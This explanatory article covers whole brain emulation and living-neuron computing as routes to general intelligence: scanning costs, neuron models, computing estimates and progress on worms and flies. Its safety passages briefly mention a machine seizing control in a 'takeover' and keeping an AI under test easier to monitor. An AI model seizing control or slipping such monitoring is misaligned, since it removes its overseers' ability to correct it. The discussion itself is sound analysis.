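# Brain emulation and living neural tissue as routes to artificial general intelligence

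## What are brain emulation and living-neuron computing, and how do they differ from today's AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as the original would and for the same reasons. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. In living-neuron computing, researchers grow real neurons in a dish, connect them to electrodes, and try to make the tissue itself compute. Both are possible routes to a machine with general intelligence, and both compete with the AI that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic design and train without copying a brain.

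### Neurons and general intelligence

Brains process information mostly with neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and fire a short electrical pulse, called a spike, when the combined input is strong enough. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it. The rules by which synapses and neurons change are called update rules, and the map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome. A connectome does not supply the update rules, and a model with the right wiring but fixed connection strengths could react to input but could never form a memory.

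A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 257 billion for an elephant, so the number of neurons alone can't explain what people can do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) cites a survey that asked about machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) sets the bar at matching humans in most or all facets of intelligence, which is harder to check. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A faithful emulation of an ordinary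 accountant would be an AGI but not a superintelligence, at least until someone ran it much faster than a human brain or made ten thousand copies.

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability or economic growth, and most of the debate is about how fast it would happen. Eth warns against confusing it with a takeover, in which a machine seizes control, since either could happen without the other.

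### Four routes

Eth compares three ways of getting to AGI, and living neural tissue makes a fourth.

| Route | What people copy | What people design | What they must understand first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI | No brain at all, though the training data are mostly records of human work | The network, the training method, the choice of data | How to make a system learn |
| Brain-inspired AI | Some principles of how brains work | Everything else, as ordinary software | Which principles matter for intelligence |
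| Emulation | The structure of one particular brain | Scanners, models of neurons and synapses, a virtual body | How each small part behaves and changes |
| Living neural tissue | Nothing, because real cells do the computing | The dish, the electrodes, the signals in and out, the training | How to keep the tissue alive and get it to learn a chosen task |

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, belong in the first row. Schons describes how they are trained in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The network starts with random connection strengths, or weights. It predicts the next word of a text, the training program compares the prediction with the real word, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over huge amounts of text, and the predictions improve as the scale increases. The process uses no brain recordings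 or scans.

The first two rows overlap. The name and original idea of artificial "neural networks" came from biology, and Bostrom included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, among the techniques the brain is known to use. But Schons thinks the networks in language models have very little in common with brain tissue, and designing one doesn't require consulting a neuroscientist.

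Brain-inspired AI differs from emulation in the kind of knowledge it needs. In Eth's view, it requires more conceptual understanding and less understanding of detail. A designer who knows why a circuit works can leave out most of its biology. Someone copying the circuit without that understanding has to keep whatever might matter, and so probably needs more computing power as well. Some cases fall in between, such as a model of a generic human brain rather than a particular person's.

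With living tissue, developers don't have to work out the update rules and write them into software, because the cells already change their own connections. But developers have less control over living tissue than over a digital model, which they can copy exactly, pause, or move to faster chips. They have to grow each neural culture (usually a flat layer of neurons on electrodes) or brain organoid (a small three-dimensional cluster grown from stem cells) afresh, and it works at biological speed. Growing human neurons also doesn't produce a human mind, because a culture lacks the connections that a person's brain forms through years of experience.

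### Simulation and emulation

A chatbot can already write like a particular person, but an emulation would also have to reproduce the internal causes of that person's behavior, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions and could write convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory from the same trace that the writer's own brain uses, or report that it couldn't find one. A diary holds so much less information than the brain behind it that a great many different brains could have produced the same pages, and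 training on the pages can't determine which one did.

The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who also put it in mathematical form. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes from moment to moment by some rule $f$, given inputs $I$, and produces outputs by a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a nearly matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once each model state is paired with one brain state. In the diary case, the outputs roughly agree, but $F$ is unrelated to $f$.

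No model would match a real brain exactly for long, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model would then behave in a way the original might well have.

The distinction between emulation and simulation matters less for general intelligence, because a simulation can be extremely capable without being a person. Schons describes today's language models as widely successful simulations in this sense. The distinction matters a great deal for safety, because the case for trusting emulations as researchers depends on their having a real person's values. A model that only imitates the person's writing may not have those values.

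### Why emulation looked like a rival

Emulation was appealing because it seemed to need only scanning, modelling and computing power, not a theory of intelligence. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting software. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move the program to a new machine without knowing how it works. Likewise, Hanson argued, people with a good enough model of each small brain unit could take a real brain apart, record every unit and connection, and rebuild it in a computer. They could get human-level intelligence this way without understanding how the whole brain produces thought.

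Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on the same hypothesis, that a database of low-level facts about the brain, together with the local update rules, should be enough to emulate it. They were also drawn to emulation because it had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody in 2008 had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

All this depended on AI being hard, as Hanson said at the outset, and for a long time that was a reasonable assumption. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson described asking AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, which leaves plenty of time to scan a brain. The method is rough, because people are poor judges of what fraction of an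 unknown distance they have travelled, and it assumed that the pace would hold.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, letting them pick more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 percent of respondents from AGI conferences included emulation, compared with zero percent of respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

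Sandberg and Bostrom admitted a weakness in the "no theory" argument, which is that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. Bostrom still wrote in 2014 that the route called for very sophisticated technology but no new deep theoretical breakthrough. The bigger problem for the argument was that engineered AI turned out not to need a theory of intelligence either. Developers got to today's models largely by scaling up training, so emulation lost the advantage that had made it look like a shortcut.

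### Engineered AI in December 2026

The strongest public models in mid-November were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code with no version for human readers, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest result is about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing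 at about twice their earlier rate (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI now does AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models do much less well at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for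 employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of task that models manage inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. These systems therefore fall short of AGI by the definition above, but they are far closer to it than anything researchers have made by emulating a brain or growing neural tissue.

### Why the order of arrival matters

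Whichever kind of machine first matches human researchers will probably do much of the research that follows. That work would fall to systems whose aims came from a training process if engineered AI gets there first, or to copies of human beings if emulations do. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that a world with emulations would soon change, because emulated researchers could design anything human researchers can, but faster, and would go on to build engineered AGI unless research somehow stopped. On this view, emulation is a stage on the way to engineered AGI, and its value depends on whether emulated people would handle that transition better than people outside the computer.

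Emulations might at least give a project more time to work on safety. Salamon imagines a project four years ahead of its nearest rival, which she says was the United States' lead in building the nuclear bomb. If the project had emulations and enough hardware to run them a thousand times faster than biological brains, four years would give them the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety.

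That number somewhat overstates the case. Such emulations would wait 83 subjective years for a month-long laboratory experiment. Their computers would also seem a thousand times slower, though Salamon counts this as a benefit because an AI under test would be easier to keep track of. The full multiplication applies only to work that consists of thinking, and it is an open question how much of AI safety does.

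Eth reports a different objection from Bostrom, that developing emulations first would add a risky transition before the creation of engineered AGI. He argues that humanity must face the danger of creating engineered AGI whether or not emulations exist, because it is ultimately more powerful. Eth replies that the later transition is more dangerous, and that fast, capable emulations would improve the odds of surviving it. This dispute hardly applies to living neural tissue, because a neural culture that somehow became generally intelligent would think at about the speed of a brain, and its makers could not copy what it had learned onto servers.

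## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to preserve it, scan it finely enough to see every synapse, trace the wiring through the images, work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a very large computer, and connect it to some kind of body. Much of this is a matter of scale. Laboratories already scan and trace specks of brain tissue, and a whole human brain would take vastly more machines and money. But nobody knows the rules that govern how neurons and synapses behave well enough to write them down, and scanning more tissue doesn't reveal them.

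### How much detail to copy

The level of detail determines what the scan must capture and how large the computer must be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels in their 2008 roadmap. From level 4 on, each level adds detail to the previous one.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in early AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
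| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The spikes of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
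| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those proteins sit |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behavior of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table need more understanding and less computing than those near the bottom. Physicists understand molecules well, but no computer could follow every molecule in a brain.

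In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the invited experts generally favored levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a more abstract model might do, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements from level 8 or 9. John Fiala, whose scheme the list adapts, thought that capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4, and more likely level 6 or finer.

Nobody has settled how much detail a brain emulation needs. The answer depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop affecting what happens above. Computers have it, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by copying what happens to its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids don't, because tiny eddies change the large ones. If the brain is like the console, a short equation can replace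 the chemistry of a synapse, but if it lacks scale separation at every scale, emulation isn't feasible.

Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change what an animal decides about a sensation, which is some evidence against models that average neurons together. But it doesn't show how much of the chemistry inside each neuron matters, which is the question that separates level 4 from level 8.

The direct test would be to build a working emulation of a small animal in as much detail as possible, then remove features until its behavior changed. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a detail-first program of roughly this kind for worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, but so far no working emulation exists. Failed models are weak evidence about which features are needed, because a model can fail if it lacks a feature or if it has the wrong values for the features it includes. The roadmap's estimates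 of the computing needed for a human brain range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

What it takes also depends on the purpose of the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behavior and learning from one that also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. The first, generic kind would be enough for AGI, but the safety case rests on copying particular people, so it needs the second. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the earliest emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to get enough of it.

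### Preserving and scanning the brain

All current methods of mapping synapses destroy the brain. At the time of death, technicians pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure. They then remove it and cut it into pieces that the equipment can handle. Slabs about a millimeter thick work well, but larger brains are harder to cut smoothly. Cutting must also lose almost no tissue, because a missing slice severs every nerve fiber that crossed it.

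The thinnest fibers are about 50 nanometers across (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometers. To follow the fibers and find the synapses, researchers want images with voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometers on a side. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometers. Researchers get around this limit by using electrons instead of light or by making the tissue bigger.

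For electron microscopy, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut or mill it into layers tens of nanometers thick, and scan each layer with an electron beam. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million a second when downtime and sample changes are included.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. At 10 nanometers a side, that makes $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels, more than a map of the entire Earth would have at one pixel per square millimeter. For one microscope working at the higher sustained rate, the scan would take

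$$\frac{1.2\times10^{21}\ \text{voxels}}{2\times10^{8}\ \text{voxels per second}} = 6\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \approx 190{,}000\ \text{years.}$$

Scanning a human brain would therefore take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 microscopes for a decade. This is optimistic, since the figure doubles at the lower sustained rate, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 microscopes for a decade. Their two estimates for a mouse brain differ by a larger factor. One is 80 microscope-years, or twenty microscopes for about four years. The other, extrapolated from a project to image 10 cubic millimeters, is 200 to 250 microscope-years, or 40 to 50 microscopes for five years. Scaled up to a human brain, the higher estimate gives 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years. All of these figures are projections, since nobody has scanned even a whole mouse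 brain at this resolution.

An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. At those prices, 190,000 microscope-years would cost about $40 billion to $1.3 trillion. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, extrapolating from the mouse and assuming that software takes over most of the proofreading.

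Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue before imaging it with light. Researchers soak a thin section in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction lets an ordinary microscope resolve about 20 nanometers. It also multiplies the volume by 4,096, so a whole human brain would fill about five cubic meters of gel.

The method's main advantage is that researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins in the expanded tissue. The labels show which receptors a synapse has, whether it excites or inhibits, and where electrical junctions link two cells directly. Electron microscopes produce grayscale pictures of shapes, in which different receptor proteins look alike. Labeling takes extra rounds of staining and imaging. Tavakoli and colleagues, who developed the expansion method LICONN, partly avoided this by training an artificial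 neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone.

LICONN is still slow. Its developers imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimeters a year and need roughly 900,000 years for a human brain. But the microscope accounts for most of the delay, and faster ones exist. A system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If it could image LICONN's tissue at LICONN's resolution, one microscope would need about 16,000 years. Scanning the brain in one year would therefore take about 16,000 microscopes. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not including chemicals and labor.

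ExA-SPIM can't do this today, because it gets its speed partly from large voxels. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that even with 24-fold expansion, each voxel would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometers of the original tissue. That is about 70 times the volume of a LICONN voxel, so the paper leaves ExA-SPIM out of its comparison tables. ExA-SPIM's designers are working on a higher-resolution lens.

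Other microscopes make the hoped-for speed more believable. The same comparison describes a method called VIPS, which took 10 days to image 259 cubic millimeters of expanded mouse brain. Its voxels were small enough for LICONN's tissue, and its rate works out to about 700 million voxels a second. If it kept up that rate on LICONN's tissue, imaging a human brain would take roughly 22,000 microscope-years. Another fast microscope in the comparison would need about 90 days per cubic millimeter at 24-fold expansion, or about 300,000 microscope-years for a whole human brain.

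| Method | Cubic mm per microscope-year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.3 | 190,000 | Machines exist; the rate is the best sustained one |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.35 | 900,000 | Done on 0.001 cubic mm |
| 24-fold expansion with a fast light microscope | 4 | 300,000 | Nobody has combined the parts |
| LICONN's tissue at VIPS's rate | 54 | 22,000 | Nobody has combined the parts |
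| LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's rate | 75 | 16,000 | Needs finer optics |

The lower figures are therefore engineering targets. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a human brain, and it would have to work evenly across thousands of sections, since a distortion where two sections meet can make a fiber impossible to follow. X-ray imaging, a third possibility, can penetrate thick samples and has resolved single synapses, but it is far too slow for a whole brain.

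Compression would make the images of a human brain much easier to store. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Software can already shrink electron-microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. A one-year scan would then produce about 5 terabits of compressed data a second, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider manageable because particle physicists at CERN already handle far more.

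### Tracing the wiring

Each image shows only a slice through the neurons, so the slices have to be joined to reconstruct whole cells. Software first aligns neighboring images. A neural network then identifies which voxels belong to the same cell, and another finds the synapses. A fiber one millimeter long crosses 50,000 images if the layers are 20 nanometers thick, and some human fibers run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Even a very low error rate per image therefore leaves most long fibers broken somewhere in the reconstruction.

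The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two neurons into one. Proofreaders look for both, and one difficult mouse neuron can take them 40 hours. For electron microscopy, proofreading has been the largest cost. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited by Schons, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

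In the largest sample of human cortex so far, about a cubic millimeter, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people.

AI can remove much of this proofreading because the errors are mistakes in image recognition, and each correction becomes a training example for the next version of the software. PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google researchers released in 2025, assembles fragments into many candidate neurons, then uses a network that has learned what real neurons look like to reject the implausible ones. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality images.

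PATHFINDER may be nearly enough for a mouse brain. Schons gives its rate as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours, or about $75 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost. At the same rate and wage, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and $180 billion. To trace a human brain for a billion dollars, the whole process would have to cost about a cent per neuron, which leaves almost no money to pay people. But many experts in the field expect software to take over proofreading soon, and the pace of AI progress since they made that forecast makes it more likely.

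Another approach is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron by their markers even if it loses track of the fiber between them. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The method would be harder to use in people, because the neurons have to make the proteins while alive. Someone would have to infect nearly every cell in a living person's brain, and one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 percent of cells.

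### Modeling fast signals

Besides the connectome, the modeler needs an equation for each neuron that turns its input into spikes. The simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $I$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the membrane's resistance and $\tau$ determines how quickly charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. In the more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model, separate equations describe the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. Modelers can also divide a neuron into compartments, because a branch far from the cell body can do some processing of its own. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some detailed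 models use hundreds.

Scientists understand these fast events fairly well. Hodgkin and Huxley published their equations in 1952, and models of this kind closely reproduce a real neuron's spikes when researchers can measure that neuron. Researchers also have workable models of short-term changes, such as a synapse that weakens when it has used up its transmitter and recovers within seconds.

Finding the right settings for each of 86 billion neurons is harder. Several combinations of settings can produce similar spikes, so matching a recording doesn't prove that the model is right. Researchers also can't record from most of a human brain. Probes in surgical patients have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time, and light scatters too much in tissue to show single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimeters. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modelers will have to infer a neuron's behavior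 from its structure and chemistry, after learning in small animals how the two relate. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of the mouse cortex. The approach would need many more relationships like this, covering every important type of cell.

### The update rules

An emulation that models only the brain's fast signals cannot learn. It might hold a conversation for a minute or so before losing track of it. To work for longer, it also needs rules for how the brain changes over minutes, days and years.

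Researchers disagree about whether a model needs these learning rules to count as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum that includes nearly all neurons, an accurate connectome and different cell types, but not learning. Schons, writing alone, says any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring. Schons's requirement is the relevant one for a machine that is supposed to do research.

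The best-known rule for how synapses change depends on timing. If one neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before another, the synapse between them gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. This simple version fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts. More elaborate versions fit more experiments, but in most of those experiments scientists stimulated cells in regular patterns, which a brain in daily life doesn't produce. Over longer periods, neurons also make new proteins, grow new synapses and remove old ones. Sleep, stress and hormones influence all of this.

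In general form, a rule for the strength $w$ of one synapse would be

$$w(t+\Delta t) = w(t) + F\big(w(t),\ \text{activity of both neurons},\ \text{local chemistry}\big)$$

To work out $F$, a researcher needs to know the synapse's state before and after a change, and what happened in between. A scan records the state only once, at death. Researchers can't return the synapse to a living brain and measure it again, so even a perfect scan of a human brain would contain the results of a lifetime of learning but not $F$, the rule that produced them.

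Researchers have partial ways to study how neurons change as they learn. They can grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way, and preserve them at different times to piece together a likely sequence, though cells in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain. They can also watch some synapses change in living animals, but only near the surface and without seeing most of the molecules involved. Finally, they could try to calculate the rule governing these changes from the underlying chemistry. Simulations that follow every atom usually cover billionths of a second, and at most a few millionths, but a memory takes minutes or hours to form. This approach would therefore need coarser simulations, which nobody has yet shown to be accurate enough.

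The rules are probably much the same in everyone, and most of what makes one person's memories different from another's is presumably in the wiring. Scientists might therefore need to work out the rules only once and then adjust them for genetic differences. But no one knows how many measurements that would take, so the cost of this part of the project is the hardest to estimate.

Small mistakes in the rules could matter a great deal. If an emulation strengthened a connection by an extra 0.1% each hour and nothing corrected the error, the connection would be twice as strong as it should be within a month. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such growth, and simple learning models become unstable without them, so a model of a person would need to reproduce those mechanisms correctly too.

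Drugs and sleep loss give a rough idea of how slightly wrong rules might affect an emulated person. Someone who takes a dose of a benzodiazepine, a common sedative, can still talk and recognize friends but has trouble forming new memories. Antidepressants can change how people respond to emotion, and a few nights without sleep affect memory and judgment. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a convincing copy and then become forgetful, emotionally flat or reckless over the following weeks. It might also end up in a state that no living brain can reach, in which case there would be no medical experience to draw on.

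Testing an emulation is slow because faulty learning takes time to show. Friends might talk to it for an afternoon and be satisfied without noticing the fault. Anyone planning to rely on an emulation's judgment for months would first need evidence of how the emulation changes over that time.

### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing for a simple case, with integrate-and-fire neurons, and a more detailed one, which corresponds roughly to level 5 of the 2008 list. The detailed case has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that tire and recover. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so there are 10,000 steps in each simulated second. At each step a neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations and a synapse about 8. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

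$$\big(8.6\times10^{10}\times 345 \;+\; 1.7\times10^{14}\times 8\big)\times 10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per second.}$$

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total. Estimates of their number range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the upper end would raise the total about sixfold. The total also leaves out long-term learning, hormones and non-neuronal cells.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about $6.7\times10^{13}$ operations a second on its general-purpose circuits. It is much faster at the dense matrix multiplication that AI models use, but brain wiring is sparse and irregular, so a simulation can't make much use of that extra speed. Dividing the operations a second that the emulation needs by the chip's general-purpose speed gives about 200,000 chips.

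Even 200,000 chips couldn't run the model in real time, because they couldn't read their memory fast enough. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to read 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the reading alone would take 9 million chips.

Most of that effort would be wasted, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second or less, so nothing happens at a given synapse in nearly every step. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how it has changed since the last one. If each arrival takes about 100 operations and neurons fire once a second on average, the work for all synapses falls from $1.4\times10^{19}$ to about $1.7\times10^{16}$ operations a second. Simulating the neurons still takes $3\times10^{17}$, so the overall saving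 is about 40-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude, which is more than these numbers support for the detailed case. With the 40-fold saving, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic.

The computer also needs enough memory to store every synapse, whether active or silent. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, which would fill 34,000 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Learning could double the total, since each synapse needs some record of its recent activity. Storing some of the numbers less precisely would bring it back down to about 3.5 petabytes, or a little over 40,000 chips. Dropping the weakest synapses might cut it to 1 petabyte, or about 12,500 chips, but nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model would still work without them.

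A reasonable range for one emulation is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, if this level of detail is enough. Schons estimates about 20,000 GPUs. Newer chips have more memory (Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes), so an emulation would need fewer of them.

Communication between chips could still raise the number or slow the emulation down. A neuron on one chip has synapses on many others, so the chips must exchange spikes before the simulation can advance far. When researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the model ran at best 65 times slower than a brain, which Schons says was mainly because chips were waiting for data from each other. Faster processors alone won't fix this. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold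 every two years. At those rates, processing speed grows 243-fold in ten years and connection speed about fivefold.

Computing is nonetheless the part of the project closest to being ready. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, xAI had already assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100s. By the estimate above, that cluster could hold at least two emulations, but nobody has the data to build one.

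### A body and an environment

A brain without input doesn't work normally for long, so an emulation would need a body and surroundings to see, hear and act on. The body could be a robot or a virtual body in a virtual room. Engineers already have fast physics software, developed largely for robotics, that simulates limbs and contact. They would still have to translate its output into spikes on the right nerves and the brain's outgoing spikes into movement.

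Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely the body must match the original. On one view, a copy in a generic body would be clumsy and perhaps not quite itself, because a person's motor skills fit the length of their arms and the strength of their muscles, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and motivation. On the other, the body only needs to be adequate, as suggested by the fact that people lose limbs, replace organs and hear through electronic implants without becoming someone else.

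The second argument is more convincing for an emulation that mainly reads, thinks and writes. But it assumes that the emulation can learn to adapt, as a patient does with a new hearing implant. If the rules for updating its connections were wrong, it might never get used to its new body, and if the connections were fixed, it couldn't adapt at all. In either case, its engineers would have to copy the original body, including its chemistry, much more exactly.

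## How far has brain emulation got?

Nobody has emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers do have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, recordings of most of the brain in young fish, and models that reproduce a few behaviors of each. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

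| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several animals | About half the neurons | Crawling toward a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned and traced by software, with proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Eye control, swimming with a moving scene |
| Adult fruit fly | 160,000 | Complete for brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming circuits, some reflexes |
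| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About a hundred neurons | No particular person's brain |

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long, in 1986 after 15 years of work. They traced neurons through printed microscope images with colored pens, combined sections from five worms, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical junctions. Other groups have since mapped about ten more animals.

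The diagram hasn't led to a faithful emulation, mainly because it shows where the neurons connect but very little about how they behave. In most of the worm's neurons, the voltage probably rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, and the effect on the next cell depends on ion channels that the diagram doesn't show. Researchers have measured only a few of these channels with electrodes. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, had to estimate many of its settings from other species.

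The worm's neurons also communicate with cells they aren't wired to. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi's team activated individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a large family of such molecules, and no simulation yet includes them.

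Recordings of neural activity in worms don't fill the gap. One large dataset covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, but each worm was recorded for only 16 minutes, at only 1.7 images a second. Combining data from many worms is also risky, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

Forty years of failing to emulate the worm's 300 neurons is weaker evidence than some people think that emulating a human brain's 86 billion is hopeless. Researchers first switched worm neurons on with light in 2005, and they couldn't record from large numbers of them until later, so for most of those forty years nobody could have collected the necessary data. The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate for its size, because it relies so heavily on smoothly varying voltages and on drifting molecules such as neuropeptides. But human brains use neuropeptides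 too, and the worm is a reason not to expect a connectome to be enough.

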